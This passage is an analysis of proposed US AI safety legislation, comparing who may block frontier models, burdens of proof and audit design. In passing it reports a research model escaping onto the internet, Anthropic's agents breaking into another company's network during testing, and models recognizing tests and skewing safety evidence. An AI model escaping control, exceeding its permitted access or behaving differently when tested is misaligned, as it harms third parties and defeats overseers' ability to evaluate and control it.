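Stanciuc reported that senators from both parties expected none of the AI bills to advance. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed Congress's unfinished work and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Lieu may have better prospects next year. Solender reported that Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House, and they have since won it.

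### Cruz's SANDBOX Act

A year before the talks on the Senate draft, Cruz proposed the SANDBOX Act of 2025. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* reports that the bill would let AI companies ask for waivers from certain federal regulations for two years at a time. A "regulatory sandbox" is a program that lets companies try out products under relaxed rules while officials watch the results.

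A company would have to explain how a waiver would help customers, make the business more efficient, create jobs or advance AI. It would also have to list the foreseeable risks and show that the benefits outweigh them. The agencies whose rules the company wanted waived would have to say how they would protect consumers. The company would have to report incidents that caused harm, and people could still sue for damages. Every year, the head of the White House science office would ask Congress to repeal or amend rules that the program had shown to be unnecessary for safety.

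Cruz said that a sandbox "is not a free pass". Public Citizen, a consumer group, disagreed, saying the bill would give companies "hall passes" from rules that protect the public. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, praised the bill.

Cruz supports both the SANDBOX Act and the Senate draft, which conflict less than they seem to. The SANDBOX Act offers waivers from existing rules that may fit AI badly, such as those that assume a person makes every decision. No existing federal rule requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so there is no such requirement to waive. If the Senate draft became law and Commerce wrote safety rules under it, companies might seek waivers from those rules unless Congress barred such waivers.

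### One biological test under each proposal

The table compares the powers in the seven proposals. "None of its own" means the company would have to rely on general law, such as the Administrative Procedure Act.

| Proposal | Who decides | Before or after release | Finding | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune-Klobuchar | Commerce secretary | Mostly after | The company broke the law intentionally | None of its own |
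| Romney | Commerce under secretary | Before | Safeguards against the listed risks are insufficient | Second review, commerce secretary |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Energy secretary runs the tests, and the ban is automatic | Before | The developer did not take part | None of its own |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce secretary | Either | Imminent catastrophic risk | Orders can be set aside or suspended |
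| Lieu-Moran | Homeland Security | Mostly after | An emergency, such as loss of control | None reported |
| Kennedy | The developer, as far as is known | Mostly after | None reported | None reported |
| SANDBOX Act | The agency whose rule is at stake | Either | Benefits of a waiver outweigh its risks | None reported |

In the biological test described in the section on release blocks, a model seemed to raise novices' success rate by 16 percentage points, though the true figure was uncertain. This result would trigger no action under the Thune-Klobuchar bill, because a general chatbot is in neither of its tiers. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal would let the developer release the model, because the developer had taken part in the testing. Under the Lieu-Moran bill, Homeland Security would have no reason to act until there was an emergency. The SANDBOX Act would be irrelevant.

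Romney's office could block the model. The test's comparison group, novices without the model, is very close to the bill's baseline. But the bill gives no number for an unacceptable increase, so the decision would depend on the office's own scoring rules and on how well the model's safeguards worked.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to link the novices' success in a laboratory exercise to a material risk of a real attack. A careful secretary might order more tests first, but the definition of "imminent" is loose enough that another could block the model the same day.

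## Bills since September with similar Commerce powers

Since the Senate talks stalled, Anthropic and several members of Congress have written proposals for powers similar to those Rozen's sources described. Three bills from November and December would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. No one has reported that any of these texts was based on the Senate draft, but they show the choices its drafters would have to make.

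### Warner's safety board and Cantwell's audits

Mark Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board and given the government access to a new model for 45 days before its release. It failed in the Senate on September 29, when Cruz objected to passing it without a vote, a procedure that any one senator can block.

Under a 45-day rule, a developer that planned to release a model on March 1 would have to hand it over by January 15. That is about two weeks earlier than in the biological test described above, where the auditors arrived at the end of January. The extra time would help with slow tests that need human volunteers. But if a test went badly on the 44th day, officials would need some power beyond access to keep the model off the market.

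Cantwell's October 7 framework would keep a model off the market until it passed an independent audit, without any official having to act. She presented it as a plan for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

Her plan depends heavily on the auditors. Suppose each auditor has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and the developer may try as many auditors as it likes. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes the model is

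1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 percent.

Congress could prevent this by having NIST assign the auditor or making developers report every audit they fail. Cantwell may soon chair the Commerce Committee, so her views on these details could matter more than the three negotiators' views.

### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

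The numbers are the same as in California's SB 53, but SB 53 also lists chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the press summary is complete, Anthropic's draft leaves out one of the two dangers Cruz named.

The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the block and make its own detailed case, whatever an independent evaluator had already found. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Officials would therefore lose the deference that courts usually give them on uncertain scientific predictions. In the biological test, the chance that the model was over the legal limit was about one in three, so the judge would almost certainly refuse the block.

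The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. A judge could still consider that harm, because the ordinary test for an injunction includes the public interest. But the developer's lawyers would argue that Congress left it out of the law on purpose.

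Calvin and Hashim both argued that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The draft would bar any agency or official outside Commerce from suspending a model, and it would bar state legislatures and courts from doing so on the grounds of catastrophic risk. Today a state attorney general could try to persuade a judge to stop a release, although the case would be novel.

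If the draft's procedure replaced export control letters like the one of June 12, the government would lose its fastest tool, and the first few days matter most in a real emergency. But the draft would also create clear authority to stop a release within the United States, which those letters do not provide, though the legal standard for using it would be very high. The critics are therefore right about speed and about the states, but a judge convinced of an imminent danger could do more under the draft than under current law.

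The rules for evaluators are also loose. Evaluators would register with Commerce and could certify their own qualifications. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim reports that the draft gives Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

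Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and with ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was weaker on those points.

Anthropic had publicly asked for more. In June it published a policy framework, which The Next Web covered under the headline *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the company told reporters its draft bill represented the framework's proposals. Both documents include a power to block deployments, and the dispute is over whether anyone could use the one in the bill.

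Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics a few days after the leak. He said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also said that policymakers had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. According to Cimino, the draft did not contain everything the company would like to see in law, and some ideas, such as its chief executive's on slowing AI progress, were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

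Mowshowitz accepted that nobody circulates a perfect bill, but he thought that offering this one as a starting point, as late as September, suggested that Anthropic would be content with a weak compromise. That seems a fair reading, because legislators tend not to ask for more than a well-informed company first offers. Hashim thought Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Both motives could produce the same text. A company that has lost two products to an unexplained letter has good reason to want a judge involved, and it would also benefit if a block were nearly impossible to get.

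Anthropic reportedly objected to the injunction power in the senators' bill, probably because of the bill's standard of proof or because Commerce could use the power repeatedly without showing an imminent danger. Anthropic's own draft has Commerce seek a court order, so the company can't object to injunctions as such.

### Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act

On November 19, Lori Trahan released a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. The original, H.R. 9925, was Jay Obernolte's bill and had five cosponsors, including Trahan and Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's July article *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revision would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and provide for corrective orders, civil penalties and court orders.

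A corrective order requires a company to fix a particular problem. After the biological test, for example, an official could require the developer to strengthen the filter that screens questions about pathogens and then repeat the test. If the result were uncertain, this would work better than having only the choice to release the model or block it. It could also fix a weakness in the July text, whose section on assessments set no fine for a developer that left a known problem unfixed.

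The new version has no binding federal safety standards, though. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the least prescriptive of the three recent bills. Without standards to cite, the office would have to justify each corrective order to a developer from the facts of the case. Independent verification organizations would still supply much of the evidence.

Trahan's revised bill also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July bill would have preempted the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte is not on the revised bill, although Trahan has said they are still talking. Preemption mattered a great deal to him, so its removal may well be why Trahan lost his support. If so, the Senate negotiators would face the same choice, since they might lose Cruz if they leave preemption out and Cantwell if they include it.

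### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on the same day as Trahan's revision, and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. It is the only one with sponsors from both parties.

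Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. An evaluator on site can learn of a failed safeguard the day it fails and ask the engineers about it before anyone has written a report. Resident inspectors can start to see things the company's way, so the commission limits how long they stay at one plant. AI companies might also hire the best evaluators away.

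Testing before internal use would cover many of the models that a block on releases doesn't cover. It might still have come too late for the OpenAI research model that got onto the internet in September, because that model was still being trained.

Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt a model. Jacobs describes this as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). In ordinary English, "immediate" is narrower than the July FRONTIER Act's "present or impending", but a court would go by the definition in the final text.

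The bill's most unusual provision would let CAISI require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing its models. CAISI could also make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. Suppose a company's largest training run used 10^27 operations and CAISI limited it to three times as much, or 3 × 10^27, the following year. Officials could check compliance against records of chips and electricity. But if better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability that year, the company could make as much progress as a sixfold increase would have allowed without them. A limit of 1.5 times would have allowed the equivalent of a threefold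 increase.

A limit on capabilities avoids this problem, but compliance is very hard to measure. METR's study of Anthropic found that the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so if CAISI had set the limit at 2, neither Anthropic nor the government could have been confident about whether the company was complying. Evaluators inside the company might narrow that range, but probably not enough to support a fine.

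The requirement for human oversight may be more practical. CAISI could, for example, forbid a company from starting a large training run that no employee had reviewed. The company could satisfy such a rule with a rushed approval, which is presumably why the text requires "meaningful" oversight.

The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into another company's network during a test, as Anthropic's models did, the victim might not have to show that the developer had been careless. This would go further than the duty of care Rozen described, which a developer would meet by taking reasonable precautions, even if something went wrong.

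Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, the standards and routine tests would begin in September 2028. CAISI needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but rules written for today's models could be out of date before they took effect. OpenAI's models mastered the UK's Zero Energy network in far less than 18 months.

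During the delay, the secretary could halt a model without the inspectors and standards meant to inform that decision, but could still rely on CAISI's voluntary tests. A better arrangement would let the evaluators start work as soon as CAISI hired them and postpone only the penalties.

Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, and Maloy, the Republican sponsor, wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking input and working with the relevant committees. The bill is therefore further along than the Senate draft only in that anyone can read and criticize it.

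### Schiff's MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of a larger AI safety package, according to his press release, which Targeted News Service carried. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime.

They also write that the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The bill would match current practice in some cases, such as the two-week delay of GPT-5.6, but it would be a large legal change because companies now take part voluntarily. A company that ignores the government's wishes now risks its good relations with the government, and perhaps an export control letter, whereas under Schiff's bill it would be breaking the law.

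Independent verification organizations would evaluate the models. On September 13, after the warnings earlier that month, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued in the post *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress should require them by law. The SAFE AI Act would give that job to government employees.

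Requiring approval would make the biological test much less convenient for the developer. Given a result of 16 percentage points with wide uncertainty, the regulator could withhold its decision and ask for a larger trial. The developer would bear the delay, so it would have a reason to run the larger trial from the start.

All three bills, like the Senate draft, will lapse in January. Even in a Democratic Senate, a new version would need some Republican votes and a president willing to sign it.

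### Showing danger or showing safety

The three bills differ most on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Congress faced the same question with drugs. Under a 1938 law, an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, received the application for thalidomide. She kept asking the company for more evidence, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. The company still could not sell the drug in the United States when European doctors linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress began requiring approval before a new drug could be sold.

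| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organizations | Government auditors whom the secretary sends |
| What the developer must show | No binding federal safety standard to meet | That the model meets federal standards | Enough to get approval | Reasonable precautions, perhaps only on request |
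| What the government must show | A danger or problem that justifies an order | An unacceptable danger for a block, or an immediate one for a halt | Nothing, until it has to defend a refusal | That the model is unsafe |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Displaced for certain risks |

Trahan's bill requires the government to show that a model is dangerous, while Schiff's requires the developer to show that it is safe. The SAFE AI Act combines the two approaches. Maloy said that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before a model is widely used, so they would bear the burden first. The secretary would then need some reason to block a model that had met the standards.

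Which side has the burden of proof matters less than it seems if the law uses the usual civil standard, "more likely than not". In the biological test, the model had a one-in-three chance of being over the limit. The developer would win under a bill like Trahan's, because the government could not show that the model was probably dangerous. The developer would also win under a bill like Schiff's, because it could show that the model was probably safe. The two kinds of bill would produce different results only if the approval standard were stricter or if there were no test.

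There is a good argument for a stricter standard. Suppose that blocking the model for five months would cost $2 billion in lost revenue and lost benefits to users. Suppose also that a model over the limit would add a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 trillion pandemic in that time, or $10 billion in expected damage. The block would be worthwhile if the chance of the model being over the limit was more than

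$2 billion / $10 billion = 20 percent.

A one-in-three chance is well above that, so the government should block the model even though it is probably safe. If the added chance of a pandemic were 1 in 1,000, though, the expected damage would be $1 billion, and blocking the model would not be worthwhile even if it were certainly over the limit. A statute could handle both cases by setting a lower standard of proof for larger harms.

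Showing that a model is safe can also be impossible, depending on the risk. For hacking, it is fairly cheap. A model would have to fail 299 attempts in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it breaks into a given network less than 1 percent of the time. At $168 per run, which is what GPT-6.2 Astra cost, those attempts would cost about $50,000. But no one could run 299 comparable trials with human volunteers in a biology laboratory before each release, and a model that recognized the tests could make the evidence on loss of control unreliable. For those two risks, a regulator would have to accept a reasoned safety case or refuse nearly every model.

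Requiring approval also changes the effect of inaction. Under Trahan's bill, a secretary with no interest in AI safety could let every model through by doing nothing. Under Schiff's, doing nothing would keep every model off the market, and a secretary who disliked one company could block its model by ignoring the application. Courts can order an agency to make a decision that a statute requires and that it has unreasonably delayed, but that takes months. A deadline for the regulator would help, provided that missing it did not count as approval.

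The Senate draft, as reported, falls between Trahan's bill and the SAFE AI Act. The duty of care and the proof request put some of the burden on the developer. The government auditors resemble the SAFE AI Act's evaluators, although they would visit rather than stay. But no source describes a rule that keeps a model off the market until the developer satisfies the secretary. To block a release, the government would apparently have to show that the model was unsafe.

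The proof request could shift much of that burden if it worked like Kelsey's letters. If a developer had to answer the secretary before releasing a model, an official with doubts could hold it back by asking good questions, without having to prove that it was dangerous. If the developer could release the model while the request was pending, the secretary might receive the answer after the weights were public.
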